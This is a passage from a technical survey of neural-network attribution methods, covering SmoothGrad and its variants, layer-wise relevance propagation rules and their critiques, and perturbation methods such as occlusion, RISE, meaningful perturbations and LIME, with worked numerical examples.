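Suppose a model's score is x + 0.001 sin(1000x), a straight line with small ripples. The ripples never move the score more than 0.001 from the line, but the slope is 1 + cos(1000x), which swings between 0 and 2. Noise with a standard deviation σ of 0.01 spans several ripples, so the swings cancel when SmoothGrad averages over many noisy copies, and the result is 1, the slope of the line. With only 50 copies, the estimate is typically off by about 0.1.

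*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) describes the same effect in terms of frequencies. Taking the gradient multiplies the height of each ripple by its frequency, so very small, rapid ripples can dominate a map. Averaging over noisy copies dampens the rapid ripples most.

Blurring helps much less where the score has levelled off. At x = 2 on the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), a noisy copy has a gradient of 1 if the noise is below −1 and 0 otherwise, so SmoothGrad equals the probability of such noise, which is about 0.02 for a σ of 0.5 and 0.16 for a σ of 1. If x ranges from 0 to 2, the recommended maximum noise of 20% of the range is a σ of 0.4, which gives only 0.006, compared with 1 for integrated gradients.

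The estimate is also unreliable here. With 50 copies and a σ of 0.5, about one copy on average lands on the slope, and in nearly a third of runs none does and SmoothGrad returns exactly zero. Much stronger noise would help, but the average slope only approaches one half as the noise grows without limit.

The choice of σ can change which feature ranks as most important. For the score 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁) + 0.1 × x₂ at x₁ = 2, SmoothGrad always gives x₂ a value of 0.1. It gives x₁ a value of 0.02 when σ is 0.5 and 0.16 when σ is 1, so x₁ outranks x₂ only at the higher noise level. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour warn that users will be tempted to pick the noise level whose map matches their expectations. They suggest averaging maps over many noise levels, which avoids a single arbitrary choice but still requires deciding how much weight each level gets.

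### A rival account with higher derivatives

Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, argue that SmoothGrad does not smooth the gradient at all. They expand the gradient at a noisy copy as a Taylor series, which predicts a function's values near a point from its derivatives at that point. Because the noise is symmetric, the terms with odd powers average out. For a large number of copies, this leaves

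SmoothGrad(x) ≈ ∇S(x) + (σ²/2) × Σⱼ ∂²∇S(x)/∂xⱼ² + terms in σ⁴, σ⁶ and so on

The first term is the plain gradient. The others contain third and higher derivatives of the score. Seo and colleagues find no term that corresponds to smoothing, and conjecture that SmoothGrad's better maps come from the higher derivatives.

But the extra terms do the smoothing. With a σ of 0.0005, for example, the σ² term removes 12.5% of the ripple in the slope, the σ⁴ term restores 0.8%, and the whole series leaves 88%, exactly as much as the blur leaves. For a smooth score, the series and the blur are the same calculation written differently, so the series gives no reason to reject the original explanation.

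The series can fail for ReLU networks. At x = 2, every derivative of 1 − ReLU(1 − x) is zero, so the series predicts zero for any σ, although the true average gradient is 0.16 when σ is 1. The theorem assumes that the score has no kinks in the region the noise covers. Seo and colleagues defend this assumption on the grounds that neural networks can approximate smooth functions, but two functions can have nearly equal values and very different derivatives. They also concede that the series requires too much computation for a real network, so they could not test it numerically.

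### Squared gradients and variance

Two variants keep the noisy copies but summarise the gradients differently. SmoothGrad-Squared, which Hooker and colleagues tested in 2019, squares each gradient before averaging. VarGrad, from Adebayo and colleagues in 2018, takes the variance of the gradients across the copies. By the definition of variance, for each pixel,

SmoothGrad-Squared = (SmoothGrad)² + VarGrad

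The table gives the exact values for three functions of one variable, with the noise level in brackets where it matters.

| Function | Gradient | SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad-Squared | VarGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 3 | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2 (σ = 1) | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| x + 0.001 × sin(1000x) (σ = 0.01) | 0 to 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

VarGrad gives zero for 3x and for any other linear model, however large its weights. Seo and colleagues reached the same conclusion from their series, in which the plain gradient drops out of VarGrad. VarGrad measures how much the model's sensitivity to a pixel varies around the input, not how much the pixel contributes. Both variants also lose the sign, as maps of absolute values do.

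Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour prefer to average squared gradients because gradients with opposite signs then can't cancel. In their deletion test on ImageNet, where a lower score is better, the squared version scored 0.157 and ordinary SmoothGrad 0.179. They also claim that noise dampens rapid ripples in the squared version as it does in the signed one. The last row of the table is a counterexample, since the squared slope still averages 1.5 under much stronger noise. Squaring prevents cancellation, so it preserves real effects but also the fluctuations that SmoothGrad was meant to remove. Hooker and colleagues' retraining tests nevertheless favoured the squared and variance versions.

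### The same numbers from a linear fit

SmoothGrad can also be computed without gradients. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) compares it with C-LIME, a version of LIME for continuous features. LIME fits a simple model to a network's outputs on altered copies of an input. C-LIME makes these copies with the same normal noise as SmoothGrad and fits a linear model by least squares, without weighting the copies by distance or limiting the number of features.

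They prove that with unlimited copies the two methods give identical attributions. Both equal

cov(S(a), aᵢ) / σ²

for feature i, where a is a random noisy copy and cov is the covariance, which measures how far the score and the feature rise and fall together. On the LIME side, this is the usual formula for the slope of a fitted line when the features vary independently. On the SmoothGrad side, it follows from Stein's lemma, a result about normal distributions that turns an average slope into a covariance. The proof allows kinks, so it covers ReLU networks. For the flat function at x = 2 with a σ of 1, the fitted line has a slope of 0.16 because some of the copies fall on the sloping part.

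So a user who can see only a model's outputs can still estimate its SmoothGrad map, though this may take many more copies. For SmoothGrad itself, Agarwal and colleagues prove that the error stays below e with probability at least 1 − δ if

n ≥ C × (G/e)² × ln(d/δ)

where G is the largest size the gradient can reach, d is the number of features and C is a constant they do not specify. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many copies, while the number of features matters only through its logarithm. The corresponding bound for C-LIME has an additional factor of d, which is about 150,000 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

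In their experiments, the two methods agreed after about 100 copies, far fewer than the bounds require. But the experiments used small networks on tables with 2, 11 and 15 features, so the result doesn't show that 100 copies, or the 50 that Smilkov and colleagues found sufficient, are enough for photographs.

Agarwal and colleagues also prove that moving the input by a distance r changes the exact SmoothGrad attribution by at most r × G/(2σ). Adding more noise therefore strengthens the stability guarantee, which has made smoothing a candidate defence against manipulated explanations. The guarantee may still be weak for a model with very large gradients, and averaging over only 50 copies adds random error.

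### Whether the removed noise was error

Backpropagation computes the plain gradient exactly, so a speckled map reflects real differences between pixels in how the model responds to tiny changes. Smilkov and colleagues accepted that the scattered pixels might be central to a network's decision, and left the question open.

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, argue that the speckle reflects how abruptly the network's output changes. They trained networks that differed only in how rounded the ReLU's kink was. Rounder kinks produced smoother gradient maps without any averaging. This is good evidence that much of the speckle comes from the function a network has learned.

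They measure speckle by a map's average spatial frequency, which is higher for grainier maps. They treat any change from the plain gradient's value as a loss of faithfulness. The table shows their averages over 1,000 images. The first two rows are for a simple image network trained on a small subset of ImageNet, and the others are for standard networks trained on all of it.

| Network | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Reduction |
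|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network, ReLU | 0.390 | 0.286 | 27% |
| Simple network, rounded ReLU | 0.202 | 0.196 | 3% |
| ResNet50 | 0.263 | 0.247 | 6% |
| ViT-B16 | 0.222 | 0.221 | under 1% |

SmoothGrad made a large difference only for the simple ReLU network. It barely changed the graininess for ViT-B16, a vision transformer, so what Smilkov and colleagues saw on an older type of network may not hold for newer ones. The faithfulness measure is less convincing because it gives the plain gradient a perfect score by definition, even at x = 2 on the flat function.

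Herdt and colleagues tested this more directly by replacing the layers that cause the checkerboard patterns with smoother ones trained to imitate the originals. For a ResNet50, accuracy fell only from 76.15% to 76.05%, and the maps became less noisy. Averaged over their ImageNet networks, the score for adding pixels back in order of attribution improved by 2%, but the deletion score got 12% worse. They suggest that the original network relies on some positions more than others because of how it shrinks the image, in which case some of the apparent noise was information about the model.

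Whether to smooth therefore depends on what the user wants to know. Finding out how an invisible change could fool the network requires the plain gradient, because such attacks exploit the sharp local responses that averaging removes. SmoothGrad is easier to justify for finding out which visible changes matter, with σ set to the size of those changes.

Developers can also make the model itself smoother. Smilkov and colleagues found that adding noise during training made maps cleaner, and that combining it with SmoothGrad worked best. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) studied adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to fool it. The maps became sparser and more stable under small changes to the input, but they could change even when the prediction stayed the same and the scores hardly moved. Bhusal and colleagues therefore added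 smoothing inside the network. In a user study, 65 participants rated the resulting maps as more sufficient and trustworthy, which is again evidence of plausibility.

Recent applications still use settings close to those of 2017. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, use 10% noise and 50 copies to map which parts of a training image influenced a prediction on a different image. Their score is the similarity between the weight changes the two images would cause in training. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies SmoothGrad to agents that learn by trial and error, with 20 copies and a σ of 0.1. Because rankings can reverse when σ changes, repeating such an analysis at a second noise level would be an easy way to check its conclusions.

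## Layer-wise relevance propagation: passing the score back through the network

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) proposed layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. The method treats the network's score as a fixed amount of credit, which they call relevance. The output neuron starts with all the relevance and passes it back, layer by layer, to the pixels. Unlike integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, LRP needs no altered inputs.

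The relevance in each layer must add up to the score. This requirement, called conservation, resembles completeness, except that there is no baseline score to subtract. A method can conserve relevance and still give useless answers. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of assigning the whole score to the first pixel of every image. Useful answers therefore also depend on how each neuron divides its relevance.

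### The rules and a worked network

Let aᵢ be the output of neuron i and wᵢⱼ the weight on its connection to neuron j in the next layer. Neuron i then contributes zᵢⱼ = aᵢ × wᵢⱼ to neuron j. Neuron j adds up all its contributions and a constant, its bias, to get zⱼ, and applies a ReLU or a similar function to the sum. The basic rule divides relevance in proportion to the contributions:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

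The whole procedure has four steps:

1. Run the network on the input and store the output of every neuron.
2. Set the relevance of the output neuron to the score.
3. Compute the relevance of every neuron in the layer below with the chosen rule.
4. Repeat step 3 until the relevance reaches the input.

For example, suppose a network has two inputs, one hidden unit h = ReLU(3x₁ − x₂) and an output of 2h. For the input (1, 2), the contributions to h are 3 and −2, so h is 1 and the score is 2. The output neuron's only input is h, so h receives all the relevance, which is 2. The basic rule gives x₁ the share 3/1 and x₂ the share −2/1, so the attributions are 6 and −4. They add up to the score, as required.

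A bias also receives part of the score. If we add a bias of 1 to the hidden unit, h becomes 2 and the score becomes 4. The inputs still receive 6 and −4, and the bias receives the remaining 2, which an attribution map does not show. Bach and colleagues suggest spreading this remainder over the inputs if necessary.

The basic rule can produce large attributions that nearly cancel. At (1, 2.99) the score is only 0.02, but the attributions are 6 and −5.98. The other rules limit this in different ways. The table shows how each rule divides the relevance of the hidden unit in the worked network. A superscript plus marks the positive part of a number and a superscript minus the negative part, and zⱼ⁺ is the sum of the positive contributions to neuron j.

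| Rule | Share that neuron i gets from neuron j | x₁ | x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | zᵢⱼ / zⱼ | 6 | −4 | 2 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε) | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | aᵢ(wᵢⱼ + γwᵢⱼ⁺) / Σₖ aₖ(wₖⱼ + γwₖⱼ⁺) | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | α × zᵢⱼ⁺/zⱼ⁺ − β × zᵢⱼ⁻/zⱼ⁻ | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| Positive-only (α = 1, β = 0) | zᵢⱼ⁺ / zⱼ⁺ | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The epsilon rule adds ε to the denominator zⱼ, or subtracts it if zⱼ is negative. This makes the denominator larger in magnitude, so some relevance is lost at every neuron. With an ε of 1, a neuron whose sum is 100 loses about 1% of its relevance, and one whose sum is 0.01 loses 99%. Neurons whose inputs nearly cancel thus pass back very little relevance. In the worked network the sum equals ε, so half the score is lost.

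The gamma rule gives extra weight to positive contributions. It equals the basic rule when γ is 0 and approaches the positive-only rule as γ grows. The alpha-beta rule divides relevance separately among positive and negative contributions, and α − β must equal 1 to conserve the total. Bach and colleagues wrote the rule with a plus sign and α + β = 1. One of their examples sets both to one half, which would give x₂ an attribution of +1 although x₂ lowers the score. In their notation, β must be negative or zero to keep the signs right.

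### When the basic rule is gradient times input

In the worked network, the gradient is (6, −2), and multiplying it by the input (1, 2) gives (6, −4), the same as the basic rule. To see why they match, suppose that every neuron in some layer holds relevance equal to its output times the gradient of the score with respect to that output. An active ReLU outputs exactly zⱼ, so the zⱼ in the relevance cancels the zⱼ in the denominator. Neuron i in the layer below therefore receives aᵢ times the sum of its weights to the active neurons above, each multiplied by that neuron's gradient. This sum is neuron i's own gradient, so its relevance is also its output times its gradient. The same argument applies to each layer down to the pixels.

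So the basic rule equals gradient times input for any network built only from weighted sums, ReLUs and max-pooling (units that pass on the largest of their inputs), if zⱼ includes the bias. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (2024) states that the epsilon rule also equals gradient times input in ReLU networks. This holds only as ε approaches zero, since an ε of 1 gave (3, −2) above.

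Ancona and colleagues reformulated the epsilon rule so that ordinary gradient software can compute it. When ε is negligible, the software only has to replace each unit's slope with the ratio of its output to its input. The two are equal for a ReLU but can differ widely for a tanh unit. At an input of 3, tanh has a slope of about 0.01 and a ratio of about 0.33, so LRP still passes relevance through a unit whose output has levelled off.

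Under every rule in the table, LRP passes no relevance back through a ReLU that has switched off. In the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the ReLU outputs zero, so the constant 1 receives all the relevance and x receives none. LRP with these rules therefore shares the plain gradient's clearest failure.

DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje proposed in 2017, fixes this by bringing back a baseline, which the user again has to choose. It runs the network on both the input and the baseline and passes back the difference between the two scores, instead of the score itself. At each ReLU, its Rescale rule replaces the slope with the change in output divided by the change in input. For 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), the input of the ReLU falls from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, so the ratio is one half. Both a and b then receive 0.5, as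 with integrated gradients, but DeepLIFT needs only two runs of the network and one backward pass.

### Why the rule changes from layer to layer

Practitioners rarely use one rule throughout a network, partly because the positive-only rule assumes non-negative inputs. Layers that follow ReLUs receive such inputs, but image inputs often include negative values. In one experiment by Montavon and colleagues, pixel values ranged from −0.5 for black to 1.5 for white. For the first layer, they therefore use a rule based on each pixel's distance from one end of its range. If the weight is positive, the contribution is the weight times the distance from the lowest value, and if it is negative, the contribution is the weight's absolute value times the distance from the highest value. A black pixel can then receive relevance where the network responds to darkness, whereas integrated gradients with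 a black baseline always gives it zero attribution.

Another reason is a trade-off between noise and detail about the class. The basic rule lets positive and negative relevance grow far beyond the score, as 6 and −4 do for a score of 2, and this can get worse over many layers. The positive-only rule avoids this but ignores evidence against a class. A common compromise is to use a signed rule in the last, fully connected layers, where every neuron feeds every neuron above, and a rule that favours positive contributions in the convolutional layers, where each neuron takes input from only a small patch. For example, *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* applies the epsilon rule with an ε of 1 to the fully connected layer of a tissue classifier and the alpha-beta rule to the convolutional layers.

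This flexibility also lets users choose rules by how the resulting map looks. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Sixt and Landgraf, 2022) quotes a 2019 overview of LRP that advises users to inspect the network's layers and "ask the human what kind of explanation is most understandable for him". This tests plausibility, so a user who tries several combinations of rules and keeps the clearest map has learned little about whether it is faithful.

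### Deep Taylor decomposition and its critics

Montavon and colleagues wanted to derive the rules from a principle, since the original choice had been mostly heuristic. They start from a root point, an input x̃ at which the score is zero. Ideally this is the same picture without the object. If the score is linear between x̃ and x, then

S(x) = Σᵢ ∂S/∂xᵢ × (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)

and each term of the sum can serve as an attribution. In a deep network, a good root point is expensive to find, and the nearest one may look identical to the original image. Deep Taylor decomposition avoids the search by applying the formula to one neuron at a time.

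The worked network shows how this leads to the rules. The relevance of the hidden unit is 2 × ReLU(3x₁ − x₂), so any point with 3x₁ = x₂ is a root. While the unit is active, the gradient of its relevance is (6, −2). The attributions depend on which root is chosen.

| Root point | Input minus root point | Attributions | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 2) | (6, −4) | Basic |
| (0.5, 1.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (3, −1) | Gamma, γ = 1 |
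| (0.67, 2) | (0.33, 0) | (2, 0) | Positive-only |
| (0.7, 2.1) | (0.3, −0.1) | (1.8, 0.2) | Squared weights |

The last rule uses the root point nearest to the input and divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights, here 9 to 1. The epsilon rule corresponds to the point (0.5, 1), which is not a root because the score there is still 1. This remaining score is the half that the epsilon rule loses.

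All four rows are correct expansions that add up to 2, yet the attribution to x₂ ranges from −4 to 0.2. Montavon and colleagues choose between them by which values the inputs can take. They recommend the nearest root if inputs can be any number and the positive-only rule if inputs can't be negative. But all four root points in the table are non-negative, so this criterion doesn't single one out. They also require attributions to be non-negative, which excludes the first two rows but assumes that no part of an image is evidence against the class.

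In a deep network, the relevance of a neuron in a middle layer depends on everything above it, so it is not a simple function of the neuron's inputs. Montavon and colleagues treat it as the neuron's output times a factor. They hold this factor constant because, they argue, it depends only weakly on the layer below. They then reuse the rules for a single neuron.

They tested a version of this on a network that detects a digit from 0 to 3 next to a distracting digit from 4 to 9. The attributions were never negative and added up to the score, as the proofs imply. Most of the relevance fell on the target digit, but so did most of the squared gradient, so the test is only weak evidence for the theory. They also applied the rules to two large ImageNet networks and judged the maps by eye.

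Sixt and Landgraf object that the constant stays fixed only while the same ReLUs are active. The Taylor formula is exact only if the root point lies in the same linear region of the network as the input. They prove that working layer by layer does not enlarge these regions, and the rules do not ensure that the root points stay inside them. They computed the root points for 1,000 inputs in a random, untrained network with three layers of ten units, and every rule they tried placed some root points outside the input's linear region. Even though the network was untrained, this result refutes the general claim that the rules keep root points in the correct region.

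They also prove that the theory does not determine the attributions. If the root points stay fixed when the input moves slightly, the result is the gradient multiplied by the difference between the input and the root point, much like gradient times input. If the root points move with the input, their movement affects the attributions, and a suitable choice of root points can justify any attributions at all. The rules might still produce useful maps, but deep Taylor decomposition does not guarantee this, so a user has to test them another way.

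### Two networks that compute the same function

LRP can give different attributions to networks with identical outputs, which breaks implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues give two such networks as a counterexample:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The two networks always give the same output, because their inner parts differ only when x₁ is below 1, and then both output zero. At (3, 1) both output 1. If we divide relevance among the inputs and leave out the biases, x₁ and x₂ get 1.5 and −0.5 in the first network and 2 and −1 in the second. DeepLIFT with a baseline of zero gives the same values, while integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks.

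One reply is that the result depends on how the rule treats biases. Bach and colleagues included biases in the denominator of the basic rule, and this version gives 3 and −1 for both networks. The scores must match because this version equals gradient times input, which depends only on the function the network computes.

That reply does not extend to the rules people prefer for convolutional layers. Suppose we change the hidden unit of the worked network to ReLU(3x₁ + u − 2v), where u and v are both ReLU(x₂). For non-negative inputs the output is the same as before. But the positive contributions are now 3 and 2, so the positive-only rule gives x₁ and x₂ attributions of 1.2 and 0.8 instead of 2 and 0. x₂ now receives 40% of the score, although raising x₂ can only lower the score.

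A defender of LRP can also answer that the dependence is intended. Montavon and colleagues designed deep Taylor decomposition to use the simpler functions into which a network breaks down its task. A method based only on inputs and outputs does not use these functions. The design is reasonable for an engineer who wants to know how a particular network reaches its answer, but it poorly suits someone who only wants to know which features the answer depends on.

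### Rules that forget the later layers

A more damaging objection is that repeated use of the positive-only rule gradually erases the information that came from the top of the network, as *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) shows.

Suppose, for example, that each layer has two neurons, and each neuron passes 60% of its relevance to the neuron directly below and 40% to the other. If all the relevance starts on the left, the left-right split is 60 to 40 after one layer, 52 to 48 after two and 50.4 to 49.6 after three. If it starts on the right, the percentages are reversed. After a few layers, the map barely depends on where the relevance started.

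The general proof treats each layer as a table of non-negative shares and the whole backward pass as the product of these tables. Under mild conditions, such products approach a table in which all the columns are multiples of one another. The pattern of relevance at the input is then the same whatever relevance starts at the output, and only its overall size changes. Software usually rescales maps before displaying them, which removes that difference.

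Sixt and colleagues demonstrated this on VGG-16, an image network with 16 layers of weights. They used the positive-only rule to produce relevance maps for the "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" scores on the same picture. After they scaled both maps to run from 0 to 1, the maps differed by only 0.000371, so neither map can show a user why the network chose the cat over the dog.

The basic rule doesn't have this problem, since it equals gradient times input. The alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1 still has it, even though it allows negative relevance. Sixt and colleagues found that much larger values of α and β prevented the collapse but made the maps noisy. DeepLIFT was the only method with modified backward rules that passed their tests. Sixt and colleagues attribute this to the mixing of its positive and negative contributions, and when they removed that mixing, DeepLIFT collapsed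 too. These results are related to the wider tests of attribution maps on networks with random weights.

One of the two main replies from defenders of LRP is to mix the rules. Kohlbrenner and colleagues (2020) used the basic rule in the fully connected layers and the positive-only rule in the convolutional ones, and their maps did change with the class. Sixt and Landgraf accept this but point out that relevance in convolutional layers mostly stays near its position in the image, so the upper layers can brighten or darken whole areas of the map. If the last convolutional layer is an 8 by 8 grid, the upper layers control the brightness of 64 areas, but the fine detail within each area still carries little information about the later convolutional layers.

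The other reply is an experiment by Arras and colleagues (2022), who tested the positive-only rule on a network that answers questions about pictures of simple objects. The objects that matter for each question were known, and the maps highlighted them well. Arras and colleagues suggested that the collapse might matter only in very deep networks.

Sixt and Landgraf trained the same type of network, which answered 93.47% of the questions correctly, and compared 1,000 maps. The highlights moved when they asked a different question, but the map looked the same when they asked for an explanation of a wrong answer to the same question. They explain this by the design of the network, which attaches an encoding of the question to every pair of positions in the image, so the question can affect the map even if the layers that determine the answer do not. The maps can therefore highlight the right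 object without explaining the answer, and a test that only checks the location will not detect this.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) suggests instead that such maps represent the input information the network used, not a score for each input. This would explain why the maps outline objects so clearly, but accepting it would mean giving up the original claim that the numbers are shares of the score.

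### The horse classifier and the photographer's tag

LRP's best-known success was revealing that a horse classifier relied on a photographer's copyright watermark. The relevance maps for horse pictures concentrated on a line of text in the corner. Lapuschkin and colleagues reported the case in 2016 and returned to it in 2019.

They then tested the explanation by editing pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, it classified the picture as a horse. These edits make the case convincing because they show that the tag highlighted in the map affected the decision.

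The case is weaker evidence for LRP on deep networks. The classifier used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises small patches of an image in one long list of numbers and scores the list with a simple function. Bach and colleagues had derived LRP formulas for such models as well as for neural networks. These models have so few stages that relevance has little opportunity to collapse. The case also doesn't show that LRP was necessary, since covering the corner of the image might also have revealed the classifier's reliance on the tag.

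### Rules for any architecture

LRP follows the internal structure of a model, so each new kind of layer, such as the attention layers in language models, needs its own rule. Existing software attaches rules to whole layers, so developers have to adapt it for each new architecture, whereas gradients can be computed automatically for nearly all architectures.

*Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) addresses this with DynamicLRP, which attaches rules to elementary operations such as addition and matrix multiplication. Software for training networks already records these operations in a graph to compute gradients. DynamicLRP passes relevance backwards through the same graph instead of gradients. With rules for 47 operations, it covered 99.92% of the 31,465 nodes in the graphs of 15 models, including the speech recogniser Whisper and the chart reader DePlot, without model-specific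 code.

The main obstacle was that the software doesn't store some of the values LRP needs. For a sum c = a + b, LRP needs both a and b to divide the relevance between them, but the software doesn't store them because the gradient with respect to each is 1 whatever their values. DynamicLRP sets aside the relevance at the addition, using a placeholder called a Promise, and continues backwards until it finds operations whose stored values allow it to recompute a and b. It then divides the relevance and applies the steps it had postponed, without going through the graph again.

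In a removal test on a VGG network, DynamicLRP scored 1.77 and an existing specialised implementation scored 1.69 (higher is better). The two performed equally well on a vision transformer. This suggests that the general approach loses little accuracy on networks that already had rules. The coverage figure shows that the program can process the other models, but it doesn't show that its attributions for them are faithful.

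The choice of rule matters as much for single operations as for whole layers. To illustrate the missing data, Lee and Millan Arias divide the relevance of a sum in proportion to the absolute values of its terms. For 3 + (−2) with a relevance of 2, the terms get 1.2 and 0.8, so −2 receives positive relevance even though it lowers the sum. Bach and colleagues had used almost the same formula in 2015 as an example of a rule that conserves relevance but gives an unrealistic explanation.

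Under this rule, the order of addition affects how much relevance each term receives. If the relevance is 2, computing (3 − 2) + 1 assigns 0.6, 0.4 and 1 to the terms 3, −2 and 1, whereas computing 3 + (−2 + 1) assigns them 1.5, about 0.33 and about 0.17. Rearranging the sum changes the explanation without changing the model's output. Anyone applying LRP to a new architecture should therefore check the rule for each operation and test the resulting map by changing the input, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the tag.

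## Removing parts of the input: occlusion, masks, LIME and SHAP

Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the photographer's tag from a horse photograph to check an existing attribution. We can also produce an attribution with this kind of edit, by removing each part of the input in turn and recording how much the score drops. This works for any model whose outputs we can see, because it needs neither gradients nor rules for individual layers.

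Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, show that 26 published methods follow this idea. The methods differ in how they remove features, which output they measure and how they summarise the results. We write u(S) for the model's score when we keep only the features in the set S and replace the rest. An input with d features has 2ᵈ such sets, which is 1,024 for 10 features and about a million for 20. A 224 by 224 photograph has 50,176 pixels, far too many to try every combination. Ivanovs, Kadikis and Ozols (2021), in *Perturbation-based methods for explaining deep neural networks*, call the number of combinations the main challenge for attribution methods. Each method below therefore tries only some of the sets.

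### A sliding grey square

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to know whether an image classifier recognises the object itself or relies on its surroundings. Their method, occlusion, has four steps:

1. Run the network on the photograph and note the score.
2. Cover one region with a grey square and run the network again.
3. Record the drop in the score for that position.
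4. Move the square by a fixed step and repeat until it has covered the whole image.

If D is the set of all features, the attribution of region i is

aᵢ = u(D) − u(D without i)

One photograph shows a Pomeranian with a tennis ball. When the square covered the dog's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply, and if the ball was still visible, "tennis ball" became the most probable label. In a photograph of a car with text on it, the most active group of units in the last convolutional layer responded to the text, but the label's score was most sensitive to the wheel. Part of an image can therefore strongly activate units in the network without having much effect on the label's score.

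The number of network runs depends on the step. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) tested occlusion with a 64 by 64 pixel square and a step of 8 pixels. On a 224 by 224 pixel image, this gives 21 positions in each direction, or 441 runs plus one for the original image.

The size of the square limits what the method can find. A small square leaves most of a large object visible, and a large one can't separate neighbouring details. No single square can cover two dogs at opposite ends of a photograph, so if either dog is enough for the label, both receive attributions near zero, like the two inputs of 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b).

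### Random masks weighted by the score

RISE, the method of Petsiuk and colleagues, hides many regions at once:

1. Fill a grid of 7 by 7 cells with ones and zeros at random, each equally likely.
2. Enlarge the grid to slightly more than the size of the image, with smooth transitions between cells, and cut out an image-sized piece at a random position. This is the mask.
3. Multiply the image by the mask, which dims some areas down to zero, and run the network.
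4. Repeat this N times and average the masks, weighting each by the score it produced.

If F is the function that gives the score and Mₖ(i) is the value of mask k at pixel i, the attribution is

aᵢ = Σₖ F(x × Mₖ) × Mₖ(i) / (N × E[M])

where E[M] is the average value of a mask, here one half. A pixel gets a high value if the score tends to be high when the pixel is visible.

The coarse grid cuts the number of possible patterns from 2⁵⁰¹⁷⁶ to 2⁴⁹, not counting the shifts. It also avoids masks that switch single pixels on and off, which can change the score erratically. Petsiuk and colleagues still needed 4,000 masks for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50, and some maps remained noisy.

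In one example, ResNet50 gave some probability to "cow" for a photograph of sheep. The map for "cow" highlighted a black sheep, and the map for "sheep" highlighted a white one. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the training data may have contained few black sheep, though they did not check this.

RISE gives each pixel the model's average score when that pixel is visible, not the drop in score when it is hidden. Suppose a model with two inputs returns x₁, and both inputs are 1. RISE gives x₁ a value of 1 and x₂ a value of 0.5, although the model ignores x₂, because the average score is 0.5 when x₂ is visible. Only the differences between pixels are therefore informative. Subtracting the average score when the pixel is hidden would correct the values to 1 and 0. Covert and colleagues point out that the corrected number is the Banzhaf value, which game theorists developed to measure influence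 in voting.

### Searching for the smallest mask

Another approach is to search for a small region that decides the outcome. In the method that Fong and Vedaldi proposed in 2017, meaningful perturbations, the search looks for the set S that minimises

u(D without S) + λ × |S|

where |S| is the size of the removed region and λ is a penalty for each removed pixel. The best region is small but lowers the score a lot.

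There are too many possible regions to try them all, so the mask may take any value between 0 and 1 at each pixel, and gradient descent adjusts these values. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass, so the amount of computation depends on how many steps the user allows. Unlike in a gradient map, the gradient here only guides the search. The evidence for the final mask is the network's score for the altered image.

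Extremal perturbations, which Fong and colleagues proposed in 2019, reverse the goal. The user fixes the size of the region, and the method searches for the region of that size that keeps the score highest when everything else is removed. The user therefore has to choose a size instead of λ.

The two goals can select different regions. For min(x₁, x₂) with both inputs above zero, setting either input to zero lowers the score to zero. The smallest set whose removal destroys the score therefore contains one feature, but the smallest set that preserves the score contains both. For max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 1), destroying the score requires removing both features, and keeping either one preserves it. The penalty can also change the result. Removing both inputs of max lowers the score by 1 but adds a penalty of 2λ, so if λ is above 0.5, the best choice is to remove nothing.

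Covert and colleagues warn that these searches may select only one of several correlated features. A reader could then wrongly conclude that the others don't matter. Dabkowski and Gal (2017) sped up the process by training a second network to produce a mask in one pass, which moves most of the computation into training.

### LIME: a linear model fitted to altered copies

LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues proposed in 2016, summarises the effects of many removals with a linear model. For a photograph, it works as follows:

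1. Divide the image into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Make copies of the image with grey in place of a random selection of patches.
3. Run the network on each copy.
4. Give more weight to copies that are closer to the original.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the score from which patches are visible. Its coefficients are the attributions.

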